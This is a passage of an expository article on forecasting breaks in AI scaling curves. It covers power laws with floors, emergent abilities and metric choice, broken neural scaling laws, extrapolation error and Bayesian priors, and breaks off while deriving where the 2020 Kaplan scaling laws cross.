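# Forecasting the next break in an AI scaling curve, and testing the forecast before the break is reached

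## Scaling curves, breaks, and what exactly is being forecast

A scaling curve shows how an AI model's performance changes as its developers increase computing power, training data, or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model). Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Their performance is usually measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly they predict text, in nats per token; lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. Several research groups have found that this loss falls along a very regular curve. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. Developers fit one to the results of small models, then use it to estimate how a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)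 report in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has worked across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that scaling laws are empirical regularities and may fail at scales nobody has tried.

A break is a place where the slope of a scaling curve changes, on axes that the forecaster has to state. For example, on some tasks models do no better than guessing up to a certain size and then improve quickly. A regime is the stretch between two breaks, over which one simple formula holds. Developers would like to know where the next break lies because they choose data and designs for models they have not yet trained. Governments would like to know so that they have time to prepare if a dangerous skill appears.

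### A power law with a floor

The basic scaling law is

y = a + b·x^(−c)

where y is the loss, x is the quantity being increased, and a, b and c are constants to fit. The constant a is the floor, the loss that would remain however large x became. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted this form to models of images, video and mathematics. They read the floor as the unpredictability of the data themselves, and the rest, which they call the reducible loss, as the distance between the model and a perfect predictor. Moving the floor to the left and taking logarithms gives

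log(y − a) = log b − c·log x

which is a straight line with slope −c. So a power law looks straight on log-log axes once the floor is gone, and only then.

A made-up example shows how much the measured slope depends on the floor an analyst subtracts. The true floor is 2.0, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss above it, so c is about 0.30. Over three tenfold increases, the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, with no break. The table gives the slopes, with the minus sign dropped, that three analysts would measure if one subtracted nothing, one subtracted the true floor, and one subtracted a floor 0.1 too high.

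| Compute | Loss | Slope, no floor | Slope, floor 2.0 | Slope, floor 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3.0 to 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 10 to 100 | 2.5 to 2.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.25 to 2.125 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

An analyst who leaves the floor out of the fit sees progress slowing, while one who sets it slightly too high sees progress speeding up, and either could report a break. Leaving the floor out is a fairly common error in practice, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that it can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. The floor is also hard to estimate for ordinary language. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate even from the largest language models of 2020, and their fits for language omit it. Anyone who reports a bend near the end of a loss curve should show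 that the bend remains across a range of plausible floors.

Theory offers little help in predicting how far a regime extends. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) on random walks over graphs that contain no power laws, and the loss still followed a power law. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the data, such as the frequencies of words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to the next.

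### Why a break on one axis need not be a break on another

Forecasters put at least six quantities on the horizontal axis: compute (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), parameters, training data, training steps, pretraining loss and calendar time. These are related, but not closely enough to be interchangeable.

Parameters and data already come apart in the best-known formula for the loss, from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

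L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. Compute is roughly 6·N·D. Suppose a developer keeps the data fixed and enlarges the model. The parameter term shrinks, the data term stays put, and the curve flattens towards E + B/D^β. On the parameter axis this looks like the end of a regime. A developer who enlarges data and model together sees nothing of the kind on the compute axis. (Barkeshli and colleagues think that this formula fits rather poorly and prefer separate curves for each quantity, but in their version too the floor depends on whatever the experimenter holds fixed.)

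DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has 70 billion, but Chinchilla was trained on more data, and both took about 5×10^23 FLOP to train. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) catalogues abrupt improvements, including those on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It lists Gopher and Chinchilla as the models at which their respective families first do clearly better than guessing on a large part of the exam. The two breaks therefore appear at about the same point when performance is plotted against compute, but a factor of four apart when it is plotted against parameters.

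Plotting benchmark scores against pretraining loss removes some of this mess. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. At equal loss, models of different sizes scored alike on twelve benchmarks. On four of these, including MMLU, scores for all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The three models therefore break at the same loss but at different training steps, because a larger model reaches 2.2 sooner. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so a loss of 2.2 in this experiment is not equivalent to 2.2 in an experiment that uses a different tokenizer or text.

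Calendar time is the loosest of the six. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. On the made-up curve above, that growth would remove 38% of the reducible loss every year. If investors lost patience and growth fell to twofold a year, the figure would drop to 19%. Loss plotted against time would then show a sharp break, even though the curve against compute had none.

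The choice of metric for the vertical axis also matters. Henighan and colleagues found that the loss of their image models levelled off near its floor as the models grew, but when the same models were retrained to classify images, their performance kept improving with size, following a separate power law.

### Whether, where, and what happens next

A forecast of a break can cover whether the break will come, where it will come, and what the curve will do afterwards. These differ greatly in difficulty, depending on whether the data come from before or after the break. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that others have predicted the performance of later models very accurately once models have passed the point of emergence, where performance first rises clearly above chance. It calls any prediction made while every model is still at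 chance an unsolved challenge.

The formula that they use for such tasks makes the reason plain:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B the score from guessing, E the loss at which improvement starts (not the E of the previous formula) and A the rate of improvement after that. As long as every model has a loss above E, the bracket is zero and every score equals B. Neither A nor E affects a single observation. A threshold just below the best current model fits the data perfectly, and so does one that no model will ever reach. Testing more models of the same kind only sharpens the estimate of B. Once a few models have crossed, each contributes a point on a sloping line, and in principle two points fix both A and E. Much the same holds for a change of slope in a loss curve: formulas that contain breaks exist, but points well short of a break carry almost no information about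 the slope beyond it. (Nor is the stretch beyond entirely safe. As Wei and colleagues point out, an ability can appear and then plateau.)

A flat scaling curve is easy to overinterpret, because it is compatible both with a model design never succeeding at a task and with it succeeding given more compute. For example, the Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than chance on it at 3×10^23 FLOP when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model as the remedy. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, then scored well above chance at 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much compute.

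Even when the loss threshold for an ability is known, the predicted model size at which it appears can be very imprecise. Du and colleagues show that, for a fixed amount of data, an ability with loss threshold η appears when model size N exceeds N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α), where L∞ is the loss floor and N₀ is a fitted constant. If the exponent α is 0.1, the predicted size varies with the inverse tenth power of the gap between threshold and floor, so a 5% error in that gap can change the predicted size by more than 60%.

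### Emergence, and how much of it comes from the metric

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a typical plot, performance stays near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rises steeply. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3's performance began to rise steeply at about 2×10^22 FLOP, and that of Google's LaMDA at about 10^23.

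In the best-known objection, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, a task might have a ten-token answer that scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model succeeds with probability p^10.

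| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.70 has learned a good deal, but its all-or-nothing score barely changes. An equal improvement from 0.70 to 0.90 raises that score enough to look like a breakthrough. Small test sets make the illusion worse. With fifty questions, a model whose true success rate is 3% has about a one-in-four chance of getting none right and appearing to lack the skill altogether.

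Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the strict metric but wrote many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on the BIG-Bench task collection appeared under two metrics. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the right option is the most probable one and zero otherwise. With roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a jump could also appear by luck in any of nearly 90,000 combinations.

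Three-digit addition is a good test of how far this argument goes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites it as a standard example of a jump, with accuracy rising from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the loss per token follows a smooth power law, then minus the logarithm of accuracy should follow one too. Fitting that power law to the two smaller models alone gives an exponent of about 0.78 and predicts 72% accuracy for the largest. Because the 1% figure is rounded, the prediction could be anywhere from the low sixties to about 80%, and it is easy to pick the right transformation in hindsight. Still, a forecaster with the two low scores and the right metric could have predicted most of this jump.

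*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that always output their top-ranked token. Such a model outputs a correct token that has probability 0.28 only if every other token has a lower probability, so the correct token's probability alone doesn't determine whether the model gets it right. In the paper's tests of 24 models, the chance of the correct token ranking first also improved along a power law. The chance of n correct tokens in a row is then about exp(−k·n·S^(−α)), where S is model size and k a constant. On a logarithmic size axis, which nearly everyone uses, this formula implies that a longer answer shifts the same S-shaped curve to the right without making it steeper, although the paper describes longer answers as sharpening the transition. The curve is always steepest at a success rate of 37%, where k·S^(−α)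 has fallen to 1/n. If the formula holds for a task, forecasting the jump therefore means forecasting the model size at which the smooth curve k·S^(−α) will reach 1/n.

That argument assumes that the tokens in an answer are independent, which they are not really. There is also direct evidence that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, by the probability that the model gives to the right option, and the turn at a loss of 2.2 remained. They also used the Brier score, a squared error on those probabilities. It improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets on four-option questions by giving every option 25%. Smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore mean only that a model is learning to guess evenly, which is a reason for some caution about the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer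 and colleagues used as evidence in their BIG-Bench analysis. Snell and colleagues also saw a jump on MMLU, and on a test of common sense, with a continuous metric.

Further evidence comes from small or artificial systems. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in continuous measurements taken inside the model. These results establish that real jumps can happen, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allow that language models may have emergent abilities. It is much less clear how often real jumps happen in large models on tasks people care about. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described researchers as divided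 over how unpredictable such leaps are.

A more practical reply to the objection is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A program with one wrong token often does not run, and an exploit that is nine-tenths complete is of little use. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that jumps on a binary metric but rises smoothly on a finer one should still count as emergent. For a forecaster, this is mostly a question of terminology. The metric that matters to the user is the one to predict, and the finer metric, where it exists, is the better place to look for early signs. Wei and colleagues had already found such signs on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the right answer was improving while the official score was still flat. They reported that this did not enable them to predict the scale at which the score would start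 to rise sharply.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Almost nothing could refute a familiar forecast like "somewhat larger models will suddenly become able to do this task", even though it sounds bold.

A forecast about "larger" models needs to specify the measure of size, such as parameters or compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher. A forecaster who had said that only models several times larger than 70 billion parameters would do well on MMLU was therefore wrong when Chinchilla appeared, unless allowed to explain afterwards that "larger" had meant compute.

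A forecast that a model will be "able to do" a task needs a metric, test conditions and a threshold. Without a fixed metric, a forecaster can claim to be right about three-digit addition whatever happens, by citing exact match if the forecast was for a jump and wrong digits per answer if it was for steady progress. The threshold should be an absolute number. "Clearly above chance" is too vague. With several worked examples, GPT-3 got about 55% on one portion of Word in Context, where guessing gives 50%, but the advantage vanished on the official test set. "Twice as good" is too weak, since a rise from 1% to 2% satisfies it. Measures based on task length also depend on the success rate required. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems of 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person 2.5 hours if the required success rate was 50%, but only tasks of 20 to 30 minutes if it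 was 80%. A forecast that AI would "handle two-hour tasks" by 2025 was therefore right by the 50% standard and wrong by the 80% standard.

The forecaster also has to keep the recipe (the architecture, data and training method) fixed or state which changes the forecast allows. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while a version of PaLM with 62 billion scored above chance, despite being trained on less compute than either. Better data or the way PaLM splits numbers into digits may explain the difference, but nobody has run the expensive experiment needed to find out. Similarly, researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Without a fixed recipe, a forecaster can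 attribute a break that comes early or never comes to a change in data quality. Some jumps also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed, so the forecast should specify how many runs count.

Finally, a forecast needs a deadline. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. This is fine as a suggestion for research, but as a forecast it could never be proved wrong, because there is always a larger model to wait for. A deadline in compute ("by 10^25 FLOP") solves the problem only if someone trains such a model, so the forecast should also include a date.

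A forecast that meets all these demands might be that a model trained with a named recipe will score below 10% at 10^23 FLOP and above 50% at 10^24, in at least two runs out of three. The test would be exact match on 1,000 new addition problems, with two worked examples in the prompt. The forecaster would also predict that someone will have trained and tested both sizes by the end of 2027. The 10% limit on the smaller model is necessary because without it, steady improvement would count as a break. If the scores are 30% and 55%, the forecaster was wrong about the break, however good the larger model is. If nobody trains the larger model in time, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong, provided that the forecaster said so at the start.

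## Fitting a curve that contains breaks

The most direct way to forecast a break is to fit a formula that includes breaks and read off where the next one falls. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known formula of this kind in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. They took it from astrophysics, where smoothly broken power laws describe a variety of physical phenomena. The formula often predicts well how a curve continues after a break that the data already cover, but its form means it hardly helps to locate a sharp break that still lies ahead.

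### The broken power law

The formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·∏(1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

where the product runs over the breaks, from i = 1 to n. With no breaks the product disappears, and what remains is the ordinary power law with a floor.

| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| a | The floor |
| b | The height of the curve above the floor |
| c₀ | The slope of the first regime on log-log axes (minus sign dropped, floor subtracted) |
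| n | The number of breaks |
| dᵢ | The place on the x-axis where break i comes |
| cᵢ | The change of slope at break i |
| fᵢ | The sharpness of break i; a small value means an abrupt break, a large value a gradual one |

When x is far below dᵢ, the term (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ) is close to zero, so the i-th factor in the product is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above dᵢ, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible and the factor is approximately (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ). The slope is c₀ + c₁ after the first break, c₀ + c₁ + c₂ after the second, and so on. The sharpness fᵢ affects the curve only in the transition from one slope to the next.

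If small models can do no better than guess, c₀ is zero and the curve starts out flat. If the slopes add up to a negative number, the error rises with scale. The formula can therefore describe double descent, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. An ordinary power law can't describe this because it either only rises or only falls.

Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can follow any smooth curve. A close fit to existing data is therefore no evidence that the formula can predict new data, and only extrapolation can test whether it does.

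A later version covers several quantities at once. In Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, a break comes where a product of powers of the quantities reaches a fixed value, so its place on one axis depends on the others. Suppose that a break comes where N·D² reaches some value, with N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. Doubling the data then moves the break to a model a quarter of the size. A forecaster might be able to find such a break cheaply, by training small models on a great deal of data, provided that their size does not hold them back first. (The formula has separate terms for that.)

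### From data points to constants

The error surface for so many constants has many local minima, and a fitting program that starts near a poor one will settle there. Caballero and colleagues therefore try a coarse grid of values for all the constants together, then start a least-squares routine from the best combination. Both steps minimise the squared difference between the logarithms of the observed and fitted values. For numerical stability, they add 1 to each value before taking the logarithm. As a result, a 10% miss at an error rate of 0.05 counts only about a seventh as much (before squaring) as a 10% miss at 0.5, so the fit gives less weight to the best models.

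To choose the number of breaks, they suggest holding back the few largest of the points available for fitting. The analyst then fits the formula to the smaller points with no break, one break, two breaks and so on, and keeps the number that best predicts the points held back. The same check can show whether to discard the smallest points, for instance because an early sharp break makes them irrelevant. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, but it gives no reason to include a break beyond the largest model, because such a break changes none of the points held back.

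The choice of formula matters as much as the number of breaks. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a simpler broken law, the sum of a floor and two power laws. The steeper power law dominates at first and the shallower one later, so a forecaster who uses this formula can predict a slowdown at a break but not an acceleration, whatever the data.

Other formulas describe curves that bend without a break. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict how a scene changes when a robot moves. They describe the error as A·C^(α − γ·ln C) + E, where C is compute and E is the floor. On log-log axes, the slope of this curve changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Over a short range, the curve is hard to distinguish from one with a very gradual break.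 Over a longer range the two differ, because a broken power law settles to a new constant slope while this curve keeps bending.

### How well it extrapolates

Caballero and colleagues tested their broken law against four older formulas on a public benchmark assembled by Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai. The benchmark contains 72 curves for image classification and 20 for language tasks, all plotted against the amount of training data. The older formulas were a power law without a floor, one with a floor, one that also allows for a flat start, and an S-shaped curve that runs from the level of random guessing down to the floor. They fitted each formula to the points with less training data and used it to predict the points with more. The broken law made the best prediction on 69% of the image curves and 75% of the language curves. The next-best formula in each group did so on 14% and 10%.

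These percentages measure how often the broken law won, not by how much. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison on these curves and several other collections of curves. The table shows the average error of the predictions as an approximate percentage. The last column is for their own method, a neural network trained on artificial curves.

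| Curves | Power law with floor | S-shaped | Broken law | Lee and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 8.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Language (44) | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Language-model training, ColPret collection (192) | 5.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Double descent (16) | 11.4% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 3.4% |

On the image curves, the broken law is practically tied with the S-shaped formula, because it often does better but sometimes does much worse. In the original results, for example, it missed by 15% to 21% on five of the six curves for one type of network on the Caltech101 image set, and a plain power law did better on all five. On ColPret it was the worst of all the formulas, and a plain power law had about half its error (leaving out a few fits that failed). On double descent it had about half the error of the next-best formula. The extra constants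 seem to reduce error when a curve has an unusual shape and increase it otherwise.

All these tests concern the stretch after a break. Caballero and colleagues state that, unless they say otherwise, each of their plots shows the region around a single break, and that this break lies among or next to the points used for fitting. They therefore tested whether the formula can predict what a curve does once it has started to turn, which is much easier than predicting the break itself. Their most distant extrapolation reaches scales more than 100,000 times larger than any in the fit. That is good evidence that a regime can last a long time, but not that anyone could have predicted where it would start or end.

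Too little data can also be a problem. OpenAI published GPT-3's scores for eight model sizes, which left seven points to fit and one to predict. A formula with one break has six constants, only one fewer than the number of points fitted. Seven points were enough on some tasks, but on many others the scores varied too much between training runs, and Caballero and colleagues say that an accurate extrapolation would need considerably more points.

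### The addition experiment

Caballero and colleagues also looked for the earliest point at which their formula could predict a sharp break. They trained a tiny transformer, with a single block of layers, to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so they could train more than 1,000 models for each training-set size, differing only in the random seed, and average the results.

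The curve turns sharply downwards at about 415 training examples. The fit predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when it included some points at 720 examples or more, 1.7 times the number at the break, so it could not have forecast the break in advance.

Noise was part of the reason, so they repeated the exercise without any. They generated data from the formula they had fitted to the addition task, then tried to recover the curve from those data. This is about as favourable a case as possible, since the formula is exactly right and every point lies on the curve. Recovering the curve still required data up to about 415 examples, where the break occurs.

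They draw three limits from this:

- If a curve has a sharp enough break, the fitted points must extend to a certain scale before a perfect extrapolation is possible, however many training runs the forecaster averages.
- If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.
- If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitted point, the points before it are often useless for predicting what comes after.

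The last of these has exceptions. In some of their fits, only one point lay beyond the final break. One point cannot determine a slope, so the earlier points must have helped determine it.

### Why a sharp break stays hidden until it is close

Calculating how much a coming break has already lowered the curve shows why. The break multiplies the curve's height above the floor by (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f). The table shows the reduction, as a share of that height, for a break that changes the slope by c = 1.

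| Largest scale observed | Gradual break (f = 1) | Medium (f = 0.3) | Sharp (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of d | 9% | 0.01% | 0.000000001% |
| One-quarter of d | 20% | 0.3% | 0.00001% |
| Half of d | 33% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| Four-fifths of d | 44% | 11% | 1% |
| d | 50% | 19% | 7% |

Halfway to the break (x = d/2), a gradual break (f = 1) has already lowered the curve by a third, while a sharp one (f = 0.1) has lowered it by a hundredth of a percent. Well before the break, the fractional reduction is approximately c·f·(x/d)^(1/f), so halving x divides the reduction by 2^(1/f), which is 2 for the gradual break and 1,024 for the sharp one.

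Ordinary variation between training runs is far larger than 0.01%. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the validation loss of a model with 50 million parameters varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0027, and up to three times that with high learning rates or small batches. If the loss is 1 nat above its floor, the sharp break has lowered it by 0.0001 nats at the halfway point. A forecaster would have to average about 750 runs to make the standard error as small as that drop, and several times as many to be confident that the drop is real.

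Four-fifths of the way to the break, the signal is 0.01 nats, and a handful of runs could reveal it if the forecaster knows exactly where the unbroken curve would have been. But by then the break is only 25% further along the horizontal axis. If that axis is compute, and compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the break is about seven weeks away.

In exact arithmetic, enough noiseless data from any stretch before the break would determine the whole curve, so the figure of 415 from the noiseless simulation depends partly on the precision of the fitting software. A better routine might recover the curve from data that stop somewhat earlier, but that would help little in practice because real data are noisy.

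Gradual breaks give much more warning, but they are hard to locate. The early signal depends on c and d in combination, so a small break nearby looks much like a large one further off. Suppose two curves have f = 1, one with a slope change of 1 at scale d and the other with a slope change of 2 at scale 2d. Up to one-tenth of d, the curves differ by at most about 0.2%. At 10d, the first break has reduced the height above the floor to 9% of its value without the break, and the second has reduced it to 3%. A forecaster with data up to one-tenth of d could see that the curve is bending, but would need very precise measurements to tell which break was coming.

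### How errors grow with distance

Even with no further break, a forecast becomes less reliable the further it reaches. If the floor is known, fitting a power law amounts to drawing a straight line through logarithms, and the growth of the error is a textbook calculation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, apply it to scaling laws. If the measurement at scale j is off by a small amount, the prediction is off by that amount times

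hⱼ = 1/K + (u* − ū)(uⱼ − ū)/Σ(uₖ − ū)²

Here K is the number of scales measured, uⱼ the logarithm of scale j, ū the average of these logarithms and u* the logarithm of the scale to predict. Suppose a developer measures four model sizes, each twice as large as the one before. A 1% error in the measurement at the largest size causes a 1% error in the prediction for a model twice that size, and a 3.7% error for a model about 1,000 times that size. If all four measurements have independent errors of 1%, the typical error of the prediction is 1.2% at twice the largest size, 2.1% at eight times and 5.2% at about 1,000 times.

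The error grows fairly slowly, with the logarithm of the distance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) plots the resulting forecast band for a made-up example. As the paper notes, the band assumes a known floor and an unchanging power law, but neither assumption is safe.

Lourie and colleagues show how uncertain the floor can be. They estimated the same scaling law several times from separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the data, and in related tests such laws gave good predictions up to 268 million parameters, about eight times the largest size in the fit. But the estimated floors varied widely, and predictions far enough beyond the data depend almost entirely on the floor.

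The choice of floor shifts the slope in real fits, as it did in the earlier made-up example. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that the exponent of a single power law was about 0.048 with a floor near zero and about 0.074 with a much higher floor. Fitting a single power law gave a floor of 1.04, while fitting the sum of two power laws to the same data gave 0.11.

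Two analysts could forecast from the same model, which has a loss of 3.0, using different assumptions. One assumes a floor of 0.1 and an exponent of 0.048, and the other assumes a floor of 1.04 and an exponent of 0.074. At ten times the compute, their predictions differ by only 0.004 nats, which is little more than the variation between seeds. The difference grows to 0.03 nats at 1,000 times the compute and 0.15 nats at a million times. Data from the next tenfold increase would therefore hardly help to decide which analyst is right.

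The way the floor is estimated can change which design a forecast favors. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The design now in common use did better at every size they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed, and the older design appeared to do better at some larger scale. The curves did not cross when both designs had to share a floor. The predicted crossing therefore depended on the difference between the estimated floors, which are the least reliable part of the fit.

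Another difficulty is that small models are harder to tune. Among the random training settings that Lourie and colleagues tried, 8% came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. They found no scaling law with only 4 settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. A developer who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to overstate the loss of the smallest models most. The curve then looks too steep at the start and seems to flatten later, which is easy to mistake for a break.

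### What a prior over curve shapes adds

A Bayesian method forecasts a range of values with probabilities attached, so it shows the uncertainty that a single fitted curve leaves out. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the shapes the curve might have, and uses the data to work out which shapes remain plausible.

Lee and colleagues built their prior by generating 1.6 million artificial curves. Some fall smoothly, some fall in two to four segments with breaks between them, and some fall, rise and fall again. They then trained a transformer to predict the rest of a curve from its first part. The transformer beat the broken power law on average in all four collections, as the earlier table shows.

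The prior is most useful when the observed part of a curve ends while the error is rising. The broken power law, fitted to such data, predicts that the error will keep rising indefinitely. The artificial curves always come down again, so the network predicts a fall at some uncertain point ahead. It can forecast this future break because the prior contains information from outside the curve, since people have seen in earlier cases of double descent that the error usually falls again.

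Lee and colleagues made the opposite choice for falling curves, which are the usual case. When they split an artificial curve into an observed part and a part to predict, they never placed the split in a falling stretch that would break later. They argue that such breaks are too hard to predict, "because almost anything could happen", and that allowing for them would make the forecasts too vague and less accurate. The network was therefore never trained on an example in which steady improvement gives way to something else. When they gave it the first falling stretch of a double-descent curve, it failed to predict the rise that followed, as they expected.

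This was a reasonable way to get useful predictions, but it means the network's 90% intervals are calculated on the assumption that a falling curve has no more breaks to come. Their width reflects noise and uncertainty about the slope and the floor. It would be the same whether a break at twice the present scale were very likely or impossible.

Checking the intervals against real outcomes does not necessarily expose the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes another network that learns to extrapolate, this time for accuracy on benchmark tasks. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true values, which is close to the ideal. But suppose that 3% of those values had lain beyond a sharp break, and that the network had missed every one of them. With perfect intervals for the other 97%, the coverage would also have been 77.6%. (The network of Lee and colleagues is further from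 the ideal. On the ColPret curves, its calibration score corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points between stated confidence and actual frequency, although the rival Bayesian methods did worse.)

A forecaster who wants a calibrated interval has to add the probability of a break separately, because the fitted curve gives little information about it. A sharp break at twice the present scale would change today's data by no more than about 0.01%, so those data barely affect the estimated odds of such a break. They can rule out only breaks that would already be visible.

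Suppose the forecaster believes that one in ten curves of this kind breaks sharply during each tenfold increase in compute, and that a break would put the result outside the interval. The chance of no break in two tenfold increases is 81%, so an 80% interval for a model with 100 times the compute has only about a 65% chance of containing the result. This correction depends almost entirely on the one-in-ten figure, which has to come from the record of similar curves or from other knowledge about what drives the trend.

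## Inferring a break from trends that cannot both continue

A sharp break leaves almost no mark on a scaling curve before it arrives, but a forecaster can sometimes still work out the latest point by which it must come, though it may come much sooner. If two fitted trends contradict each other beyond some scale, at least one of them must change by that scale. A single trend must also change before it passes a fixed limit. For example, a benchmark score of 70% that rises ten points a year must slow down within three years, however steady the rise has been.

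A fixed limit is of little help if nobody knows where it lies. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss of language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters as

L = (3.1×10^8/C)^0.050

Here C is compute in petaflop-days (8.64×10^19 FLOP each), split optimally between model size and training. In the formula, the loss falls towards zero as compute grows. Real text is partly unpredictable, so the true loss has a floor and the formula must fail somewhere. It fails by the time C reaches 3×10^8 if the floor is 1 nat, or about 9×10^4 if the floor is 1.5 nats. Kaplan and colleagues did not know the floor, but they found another bound by comparing two of their laws.

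### Where the laws of 2020 cross

The other law gives the lowest loss that a large model can reach when it has only D tokens of text to learn from:

L = (5.4×10^13/D)^0.095

To fit it, they trained a model on subsets of their data and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell.

The number of tokens used in a compute-efficient run connects the two laws. The experiments suggested that developers should spend extra compute mostly on bigger models, with N growing as C^0.73. Since compute is roughly 6·N·D, the number of tokens, D, then grows only as about C^0.26. By the data law, the lowest attainable loss therefore falls as C^(−0.095×0.26), or about C^(−0.025) (the paper rounds the exponent to 0.03). The compute law has the loss falling with an exponent twice as large, so beyond some point it predicts a lower loss than any model could reach with the run's training text.

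Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop-days (8.6×10^23 FLOP), 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these values were "highly uncertain" and could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. The largest dataset used to fit the data law had 23 billion tokens, less than a fortieth of the 10^12 at the crossing.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives the obvious interpretation, that the laws break down at or before the point where the trends cross. It also offers a bolder conjecture, that models would by then have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text. If so, transformers would reach their best performance around the crossing, and 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language is.

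### Why the crossing is so hard to place

Two curves a·x^(−α) and b·x^(−β) meet where they are equal. Dividing both sides by b·x^(−α) gives a/b = x^(α−β), so

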